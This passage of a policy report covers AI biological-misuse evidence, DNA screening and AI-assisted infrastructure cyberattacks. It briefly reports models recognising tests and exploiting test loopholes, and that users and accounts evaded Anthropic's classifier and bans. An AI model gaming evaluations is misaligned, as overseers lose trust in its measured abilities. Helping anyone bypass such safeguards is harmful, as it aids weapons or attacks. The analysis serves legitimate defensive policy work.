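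The manual work therefore looks easier than the overall result suggests. Twelve of the 56 people succeeded, a rate of 21%, but the rate was 41% among the 29 who made the right choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped worse with poorly written questions. They therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Correct advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%, because the people who made the right choice may also have been more capable.

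The null result therefore may not hold for the models of late 2026, which give better advice. But inexperienced people would still have to carry out that advice, so higher scores on question sets can't replace a new trial. Researchers would learn more from that trial if it also included people with some training, whom both laboratory studies left out.

### What developers have concluded

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish a trial of it. Many have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 more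 strictly that year partly because its own trials had found notable uplift. They add that uplift studies before theirs had been extremely small, some with only eight to ten participants.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, the company treats that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

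The decision about Opus 5.5 is consistent with the laboratory study's null result. Hong and colleagues tested whether older models measurably increased the number of novices who completed a set of tasks, while Anthropic had to decide whether it could safely assume that a much newer model would not give dangerous help. A company can reasonably decline to make that assumption even without proof that anyone could use the model to build a weapon.

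The higher threshold is harder to test. Experts can check a plan for a known weapon against what they already know to work. They cannot do this for a novel weapon, and nobody could responsibly build one to see whether the plan works. Judgements about Mythos 5.2 therefore depend heavily on indirect signs of scientific ability.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. There are good reasons for this doubt. Once models score near the top of a question set, even a large improvement barely changes their scores, and laboratory trials take too long to give warning before a release. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in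 tests.

In the latest outside assessment of an OpenAI model, SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, but described the changes from earlier models as mixed and saw no distinct step change. That is mildly reassuring about the model, though the tests might have missed a sudden jump.

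## Reported cases of suspected biological misuse

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a biological attack prepared with AI. The known cases are ambiguous. Two AI companies found users whose research or questions worried them, and Indian police broke up an alleged poisoning plot whose main suspect had reportedly consulted a chatbot. Other cases may well remain secret. After an attack, investigators might never learn that the attacker had used AI unless they obtained the attacker's chats.

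### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. Much of it concerns other misuse, such as hacking and fraud, but one chapter describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could also have helped develop biological weapons. Three involved viruses and two involved toxins. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to how biologists normally use Claude.

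The company withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents. It described the users as working scientists and said they had hidden their location to get around its ban on use from certain countries.

| Field | Apparent user | Help from Claude | Did the safety classifier stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Researchers seeking a grant for work at a military institute | Editing of research documents | It blocked the grant application but not the later editing |
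| Virus | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Study planning, data analysis and editing | No, but only Claude's weakest models gave help |
| Virus | An applicant from a state-associated disease laboratory | A complete draft of a grant application | No |
| Toxin | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Computational research | Largely not |
| Toxin | A researcher in a national public research programme | Computational research and progress reports | Largely not |

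Claude gave some help in all five cases, so several news headlines, such as WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, are only partly right. The toxin research went ahead largely unimpeded, and Anthropic says this was by design. It had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were trained scientists working on new compounds.

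The help ranged from clerical to scientific. The researcher who used the weakest models exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the benefit was small and mainly clerical. Those models could not do expert-level biology. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the disease laboratory's grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. That is scientific work, although somebody would still have to carry out the experiments.

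Anthropic could see what Claude produced, but not how well or how quickly the scientists would have worked without it, so how much Claude helped them is unknown. None of the five cases involved the company's most capable models.

Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the case linked to a military institute, it also alerted government authorities and other AI companies, but the people running the service behind those requests regained access within days. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from a region where the company does not offer it, so it did not have to establish that either of them was working on a weapon.

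Anthropic concludes that significant dual-use research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, often with some awareness that the work could be misused. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm or that the cases show that biological threats assisted by Claude are imminent. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist pursuing nefarious ends. An AI-enabled threat event requires an intention to harm, so none of the five cases qualifies on the published evidence.

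### Thirty-five research efforts in 30 days

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

Some coverage blurred this distinction. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. Fewer than 35 deserved concern, but nobody outside the company knows how many. The physician Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company neither identified the projects nor said how many had the potential for misuse.

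The count shows that scientists at these institutions want American AI models enough to evade a ban, but not that their research is unusually dangerous. A similar search of American or European universities would presumably also find some dual-use work, and Anthropic published no such comparison.

All this evidence is available because Anthropic chose to look for it and publish it. Gounder notes that no US law required either step. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to share such evidence publicly, so we can learn very little about what happens on other companies' services from their silence.

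### Why vaccine research and weapons research can look alike

A team developing a vaccine has to understand how a virus causes disease and how the body fights it. It usually grows the virus and infects animals to test whether the vaccine protects them. A weapons team could want the same knowledge and run many of the same experiments. Toxins can also be used in both medicine and weapons. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraine.

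The two kinds of work are harder to tell apart when scientists are writing grant applications and planning studies than later, when one team starts clinical trials and the other starts work on delivering the agent to a target. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times reporter Dustin Volz that the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the military institute's work into a weapon.

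The scientists themselves may not know either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation that secretly developed and produced biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director before he defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle. If an AI company had asked one of the others what the work was for, that scientist could have sincerely given the wrong answer.

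Biopreparat, which hid Soviet bioweapons work behind civilian research, shows that an innocent explanation isn't proof of innocence. But if innocent explanations were themselves treated as suspicious, no scientist could ever clear their name, and almost every infectious disease laboratory would be under suspicion. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors use the ambiguity of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". That may be true of some, but honest researchers would leave the same kind of record.

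The users' secrecy is also weaker evidence of weapons work than it first appears. Hiding one's location suggests weapons work only if weapons scientists do it more often than other scientists. Where Anthropic does not offer Claude, everyone who wants to use it has to get around the restriction, including vaccine researchers.

In one of the toxin cases, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. This is harder to explain as an attempt to get access to Claude, because access doesn't require vague reports. It could be a sign of a weapons programme, but the researcher could also have been following confidentiality rules or protecting an unpublished discovery.

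Evidence from outside the chats would be more useful. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money, and other signs that the country has an active weapons programme would help to settle such a case. An AI company may know some of this, but intelligence agencies are much better placed to find the rest. In the meantime, the company has to decide whom to serve. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were in an uncomfortable position, making such value judgements without democratic oversight, as WDBO reported.

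### How outside experts read the cases

Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, read the report before its release and told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also read the report in advance and saw in it real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

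Koblentz was much more cautious, and told Gounder that nobody could determine from the cases whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. The pathogens occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military connection is not proof of weapons work either, because the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases that could endanger its troops. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help that American and European researchers can get.

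The experts start from different assumptions. Weber holds that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. Anyone who shares that view will think a project at a military institute in one of those countries is more likely to be part of a weapons programme. But that is a judgement about particular countries, and Anthropic has not named the ones involved. Weber stated as fact that the users were weapons developers, but the company had left that open, and the cautious reading fits the published evidence better.

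Weber recommends that companies restrict the most capable biological tools to trusted researchers, and Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion. This recommendation is easier to defend than the description of the cases, because a single wrong guess could be catastrophic even if none of the five scientists was building a weapon. But honest scientists in the excluded countries would lose a tool that could help them develop vaccines and medicines, including against the diseases in these cases.

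### Questions put to ChatGPT

Anthropic's cases involve skilled people with unclear intentions. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on a very different group of users, hundreds of people who had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the chatbot had given some of them detailed answers, and experts who reviewed the exchanges thought some of the answers could be used in a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, which US law did not require.

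The requests date from the summer of 2025 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating in the autumn. Employees reportedly said that even high school biology students could follow some of the answers.

These requests were explicit, so their content is less ambiguous than a vaccine study, but some of the people asking may have been testing the chatbot, writing fiction or satisfying a morbid curiosity. A few hundred people is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, though one serious and capable person would be enough to carry out an attack.

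Written answers also provide only limited help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, held that same summer, very few novices completed the core laboratory tasks even with AI. This result is somewhat reassuring about viruses, which the trial was designed to model, but less so about poisons, some of which are much easier to make.

### The Hyderabad ricin case

The known case closest to an AI-assisted attack is an alleged plot to poison the public in India with ricin, a toxin from castor beans. Police arrested a doctor from Hyderabad in November 2025. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two other men with conspiring to carry out mass poisoning under the guidance of handlers linked to Islamic State, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026).

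The claim that AI was involved comes from a private company, Indago Technologies. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites the company's assessment that the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to look into materials and possible suppliers.

Accounts differ on how far the plot had got. Alexe writes that investigators concluded the doctor had not yet isolated ricin or turned it into a weapon. The Siasat Daily's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor in bioterror conspiracy linked to ISIS* reports that the agency alleges the doctor had extracted some ricin. Police stopped the plot before anyone carried out an attack.

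If the allegations are true, the intention to harm is much clearer in this case than in any of Anthropic's, but there is no evidence that the chatbot made a difference. The doctor had medical training and was also using search engines, which may have turned up the same information. People were plotting to use ricin long before chatbots existed. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced only crude, impure toxin.

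## Screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks and other biological defences

Some defences against biological weapons work equally well whether an attacker got advice from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Screening orders for synthetic DNA lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds (P in the formula for expected harm), while early detection, vaccines and protective equipment reduce the harm if one does (h). The number of people or governments that try (N) may also fall if they expect to fail or be punished.

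### How suppliers screen orders

Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that build it to match a sequence the customer sends. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with machines called benchtop synthesisers. Either way, synthesis turns a digital design into physical material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls this step the key chokepoint for stopping misuse.

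A supplier checks who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a plausible need for the material. It also uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, a member of staff investigates, and may ask to see a licence or contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

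A match isn't evidence of bad intent, since vaccine researchers need genetic material from dangerous pathogens too. The software raises false alarms and misses some things it should catch. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, compare screening to a slice of Swiss cheese, which has holes but can be stacked with other slices, such as export controls and laboratory oversight. They also report that major suppliers strengthened their screening software after a 2025 study of AI-designed proteins. Google DeepMind has since developed a trial version of a watermark for such proteins, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. The watermark would help suppliers recognise AI-generated designs, but only from tools whose developers adopt it.

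Screening DNA orders does not protect against toxins extracted from plants, such as the ricin in the alleged Hyderabad plot.

### From voluntary checks to legal duties

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024, a White House framework made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, which appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

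NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that such software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

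The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that about 75% of US life-science research has federal funding, but the federally funded share of DNA orders could be quite different, because pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers. More importantly, a would-be terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy will make little difference to such a person unless suppliers decide to screen everybody. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026).

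Only Congress can close this gap for good, because a later president could rewrite the policy. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would cover every supplier that sells to US customers. It provides for audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's summary (2026). A House bill followed in August. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

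Support for a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for one. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American synthetic DNA companies, which would have to obey the law, also signed.

The table draws on Mehta and Hopkins for the rules outside the United States.

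| Place | Measure | Who would have to comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers that serve them | Taking effect in stages |
| United States | Senate bill | Every supplier to US customers | Not passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
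| United Kingdom | Screening guidance from 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody, though some large suppliers have pledged to screen | No bill reported |

### Detecting an outbreak

If prevention fails, the damage depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the outbreak. Health services usually learn of one from sick patients, who may have been infectious for days and whose first symptoms can look like flu. The Belfer Center concludes that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

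Detecting an outbreak a few days sooner can matter a great deal. If infections double every four days, officials who discover it 12 days earlier will face one eighth as many cases, and may still be able to trace and isolate them. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, but an early warning would still let doctors start treating people sooner.

Wastewater monitoring can give early warning of an outbreak because infected people shed traces of many pathogens, often before they see a doctor. Air sampling in busy buildings can serve a similar purpose. Most of this monitoring tests for particular known pathogens, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could also detect unexpected pathogens, including engineered ones.

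The Belfer Center's most detailed proposals for such a system are in *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the White House homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025. The report recommends a nationwide monitoring network with legal targets for coverage and speed, and a dedicated fund that would release emergency money automatically. In an interview with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, she described ubiquitous early warning as the critical element now missing from US defences.

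Detection helps only if officials act on it. An unfamiliar sequence in a city's sewage will usually be harmless, and officials who have responded to several false alarms may hesitate when the threat is real.

### Finding the source

Investigators first have to establish whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, which can be very hard. Experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect.

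Genetic engineering can leave recognisable signs in an organism. Under a programme called FELIX, US intelligence researchers have developed tools for finding these signs. Sherwood-Randall recommends turning FELIX into a permanent service, with a reference library of the signs typical of laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and new tools for identifying AI-designed biological agents.

Such evidence can show that somebody altered an organism and may suggest where, but not who released it or why. It is little help if the attacker used an unaltered natural strain. A government that wants to accuse another state will also need intelligence from people, communications or finance, so Sherwood-Randall wants health, agriculture, intelligence and police agencies to share data.

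### Limiting the harm after a release

Well-fitting masks and clean indoor air help against many airborne pathogens, even before anyone has identified the one responsible. Vaccines and most drugs are more specific, so a stockpile of smallpox vaccine would not help against influenza.

Governments can prepare for less familiar viruses by developing prototype vaccines for whole viral families, then adapting the closest one when an outbreak begins. They also need factories that can switch production quickly and hospitals that are ready to test new treatments. The United States assembled much of this during COVID-19 through Operation Warp Speed, its emergency vaccine programme. Sherwood-Randall proposes arranging this capacity before an emergency, with a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree in advance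 to provide aircraft to the US military in a crisis.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) argues that AI-designed viruses don't make such preparations obsolete. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI can help people modify existing viruses but can't yet invent entirely new ones, so defence still depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of viruses we already know. This seems right for the near term, though an altered virus might resist a vaccine or drug made for the original. That is a reason to spend more on adaptable vaccines and general protection, and to rely less on large stocks of any single product.

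### Deterrence by resilience

Governments have traditionally tried to deter attacks by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment) or by persuading attackers that an attack won't work (deterrence by denial). Sherwood-Randall's report finds both increasingly insufficient for biological weapons, because AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving more people abilities that once required a state programme. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, similarly concluded after a workshop that the usual means of deterrence do not suit biological attacks.

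The Belfer report's alternative, "deterrence by resilience", aims to reduce adversaries' confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring them any strategic advantage. It combines prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and long-term recovery. Besides the measures already described, the main recommendations are:

- compulsory DNA screening, together with federal rules for the most capable AI models and automated laboratories
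- tax credits, government contracts and some protection from lawsuits for companies that meet strict safety standards
- a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience to develop biological AI and speed up work on treatments
- more domestic drug manufacturing, to reduce dependence on China
- talks with China about the spread of dangerous AI-enabled biotechnology.

The idea is older than its name, since convincing an enemy that an attack would achieve little is already a form of deterrence by denial. The report mainly broadens the idea by treating hospitals, vaccine factories and sewage monitoring as part of national defence.

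Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that the strategic effect depends on combining all the elements. That may be true of deterring a hostile state, but many of the elements would save lives on their own. A city that finds an outbreak early is better off even if Congress never creates the new institute. These separate benefits matter because Goldsmith doubted that any administration would push through such a large programme until people took the threat much more seriously.

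### Lone attackers and states

A lone attacker usually has to obtain materials from somebody else, and each purchase gives the supplier a chance to ask questions, refuse or call the police. Controls on materials can therefore stop even an attacker who has excellent advice from an AI model. The threat of punishment is less dependable, because someone who expects to die in the attack or never be caught has little reason to fear it.

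A state can make its own DNA, build its own laboratories and employ its own specialists, so a refusal from a commercial supplier won't stop it, though export controls may slow it down. Unlike most lone attackers, a government has territory, forces and an economy that others can threaten. Sherwood-Randall therefore thinks states can be deterred if investigators can identify the source of an attack quickly. A state also gains less by attacking a country that recovers fast, and a contagious disease could spread back to its own people.

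Some actors fit neither description. A wealthy cult may have its own laboratory and no fear of retaliation, and an insider may already have legitimate access to dangerous material. Laboratory security and ordinary police work matter more in those cases.

All this suggests funding three kinds of defence. It is sensible to fund screening early because it acts on the people whom threats are least likely to deter. Attribution and intelligence are worth funding mainly as defences against states. Outbreak detection, vaccines and hospital capacity will cost far more, but they help against every kind of attacker and against natural pandemics, so they could be worth the expense even if no attack comes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, likewise calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

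### Objections to compulsory screening

Suppliers that don't screen DNA orders carefully can sell faster and more cheaply than those that do. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage, but it could favour large companies, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards prevent large companies from bending the rules in their own favour, though it draws on interviews with companies and scientists who already supported legislation. Mehta and Hopkins offer the more practical answer that small suppliers can hire outside screening services, and that public NIST standards would save them from designing their own systems.

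Zakaria and colleagues cite studies from the UK and the EU in which the expected cost of doing nothing substantially exceeded the cost of screening. These results depend on assumptions about the chance of an attack, which nobody knows well. Still, a pandemic could be so expensive that screening would be worthwhile even if it very rarely prevented one.

Scientists have reason to worry about delays and paperwork. Esvelt expects the new US policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University warns that NIST has much to do in a short time without assured funding. Better software can reduce the number of false alarms, but screening still requires money for staff and testing. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) include among their goals for 2030 cheap and easy access for legitimate customers and screening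 by more than 80% of suppliers.

That second goal is a long way off. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The figure probably understates how much DNA is screened, because some suppliers may screen without saying so and the largest ones commonly screen. Many of the others work in countries that have never considered screening. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that these suppliers start with basic checks and free or subsidised software, because demanding the most advanced methods might put them off screening.

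Mehta and Hopkins also expect American buying power to help. US customers account for roughly 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to follow US rules. They estimate that US rules could therefore affect about half of all orders worldwide. But that estimate assumes the rules cover the entire US market. Under the present policy, a supplier with no federally funded customers would lose no business by ignoring them.

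## How AI changes cyberattacks on power, water and other infrastructure

AI reduces the time, skill and labour needed to break into a computer network, and in simulations the best models can now do it without human help. To damage a power grid or a waterworks, an attacker must also understand the particular plant and get past its safety equipment and the staff who can work the machinery by hand.

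### Office networks and operational technology

Power and water companies run two kinds of computer system. The office network handles email, bills and staff records. Operational technology is the computers and devices that run physical processes. Many companies link the two so that managers can follow output and engineers can work remotely. Attackers often enter through the office network.

An industrial controller is a small computer that operates pumps, valves or motors. It reads its sensors, runs a short program, sends commands to the machinery and starts again, usually many times a second. A controller at a water tank might start a pump when the level drops to two metres and stop it at five. Staff in a control room follow the readings on screens and can change settings such as those two levels. An intruder who reaches the control room's computers may be able to change the settings too.

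Industrial control systems are harder to protect than office computers. An office can install a security update overnight, but a waterworks has to keep running, and some of its controllers may be 20 years old. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) notes that testing or upgrading industrial systems can interrupt service, and that many operators are short of staff and money. The devices can also malfunction when they receive unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed attack may cause disruption.

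### From intrusion to physical damage

Someone who breaks into a waterworks' network may be able to steal files or lock computers for ransom straight away, but to do physical harm, they have to know what each device controls and what would happen if it behaved differently. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats the need for this knowledge as the main barrier.

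Plants differ too much for an attacker to study one and reuse that knowledge everywhere. Two waterworks may buy the same model of controller but connect it to different pumps and program it differently, so a command that overfills a tank at one might do nothing at the other.

Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut machinery down when pressure, temperature or speed passes a limit. Some are purely mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure regardless of any computer command. In 2017, hackers got into the digital safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but the system shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed exposed them.

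Attackers can overcome these obstacles. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its makers evidently knew the plant in great detail. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid shows how much labour such attacks took before today's AI models. On 23 December, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. They had entered the companies' office networks through malicious emails and spent months collecting passwords and studying how each company ran its grid. On the day, they took over control-room computers, opened circuit breakers at around 30 substations and sabotaged the equipment that staff needed to close them remotely. They also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the power cut.

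Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The companies had to run with less automation for months afterwards. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The hackers had been inside the networks for most of that year without any customer noticing. When they cut the power, manual operation kept the outage short. A company that depends more on automation and has fewer engineers to send out might take longer to recover.

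### What AI changes and what it does not

A skilled team spent months preparing the Ukrainian attack, and AI could now speed up much of the digital work. Models can write software, read large amounts of technical material and help work out how a network is structured. Harry Thomas of Frenos, an industrial security company, told Sabin that AI can work patiently and doesn't need to sleep. A group that once had the staff to attack only one company might therefore be able to attack several at once.

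In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but not to fundamentally change their goals.

Most attackers still rely on old weaknesses, such as out-of-date software, stolen passwords and devices left open to the internet. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The intruders who reached controllers at American water systems in 2026 did not need a software flaw, according to Help Net Security. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and most of them also got in by basic means, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers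 much more than defenders* (2026).

The evidence for a rise in attacks is very recent. Three weeks before the NCSC reported one, its head, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise was still to come. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that he expected it because AI can find long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". At that point, software makers were finding more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in the number that attackers exploited. The two statements are compatible, because some criminals may be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

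Cheaper intrusions could lead to more physical damage even if AI gave no help with the physical part. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a plant's control system and, once inside, a 5% chance of causing damage. The chance of damage per attempt is then:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

If AI doubled the first figure to 40%, the chance of damage would also double, to 2%. If AI also let attackers try five times as many plants, they would damage ten times as many plants. These figures are invented, but they show why defenders can't rely only on attackers' need for plant knowledge to keep the number of damaging attacks low.

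AI may lower that barrier too. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky thinks industrial firms are asking public AI models about their operational technology problems, and that the knowledge these models accumulate will eventually help attackers. This prediction depends on models learning from those conversations and repeating what they learned. An attacker with general knowledge of a type of equipment would still have to find out how a particular plant uses it.

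### Tests against industrial systems

Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete plan. The models received information about a possible target and had to work out the steps to a given objective.

Sabin reports that three of the models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2%. Defenders should still take the foreign model seriously, because its developer can't watch for misuse.

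These figures warrant caution. Frenos sells security services, so it benefits if infrastructure companies worry about AI. It withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or check whether some low scores came from refusals rather than a lack of skill. It also tested planning rather than attacks on live plants, and as with the planning exercises in biology, a plan that looks sound may fail in practice. However, Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple set-up and that better tools could have raised the scores.

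Booz Allen, an American consultancy that also sells cyber defence, let AI agents act on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a foothold at the edge of the network to the industrial control network. They navigated unfamiliar systems and adapted when something blocked them.

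That is stronger evidence than a written plan, because the equipment moved. It also fits with a test from the previous month. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that in that test, Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. But moving a machine in a laboratory is much easier than causing lasting damage at a working plant, which has safety systems and engineers on duty.

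### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no product to sell and has tested models repeatedly on the same tasks, so its results are better evidence of how fast AI is improving. One of its measures is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete was growing. In November 2025 the institute put the doubling time at eight months, or nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. They succeeded on almost every attempt at the longest tasks,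 which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so these tasks can no longer show the limits of the best models.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026, none of which finished either of the two ranges then in use. The table compares their best runs with later results.

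| Range | What it simulates | Best run, models up to February 2026 | Later results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended office network | 22 of 32 steps | Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts by May |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | 3 of 7 steps | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts by May |
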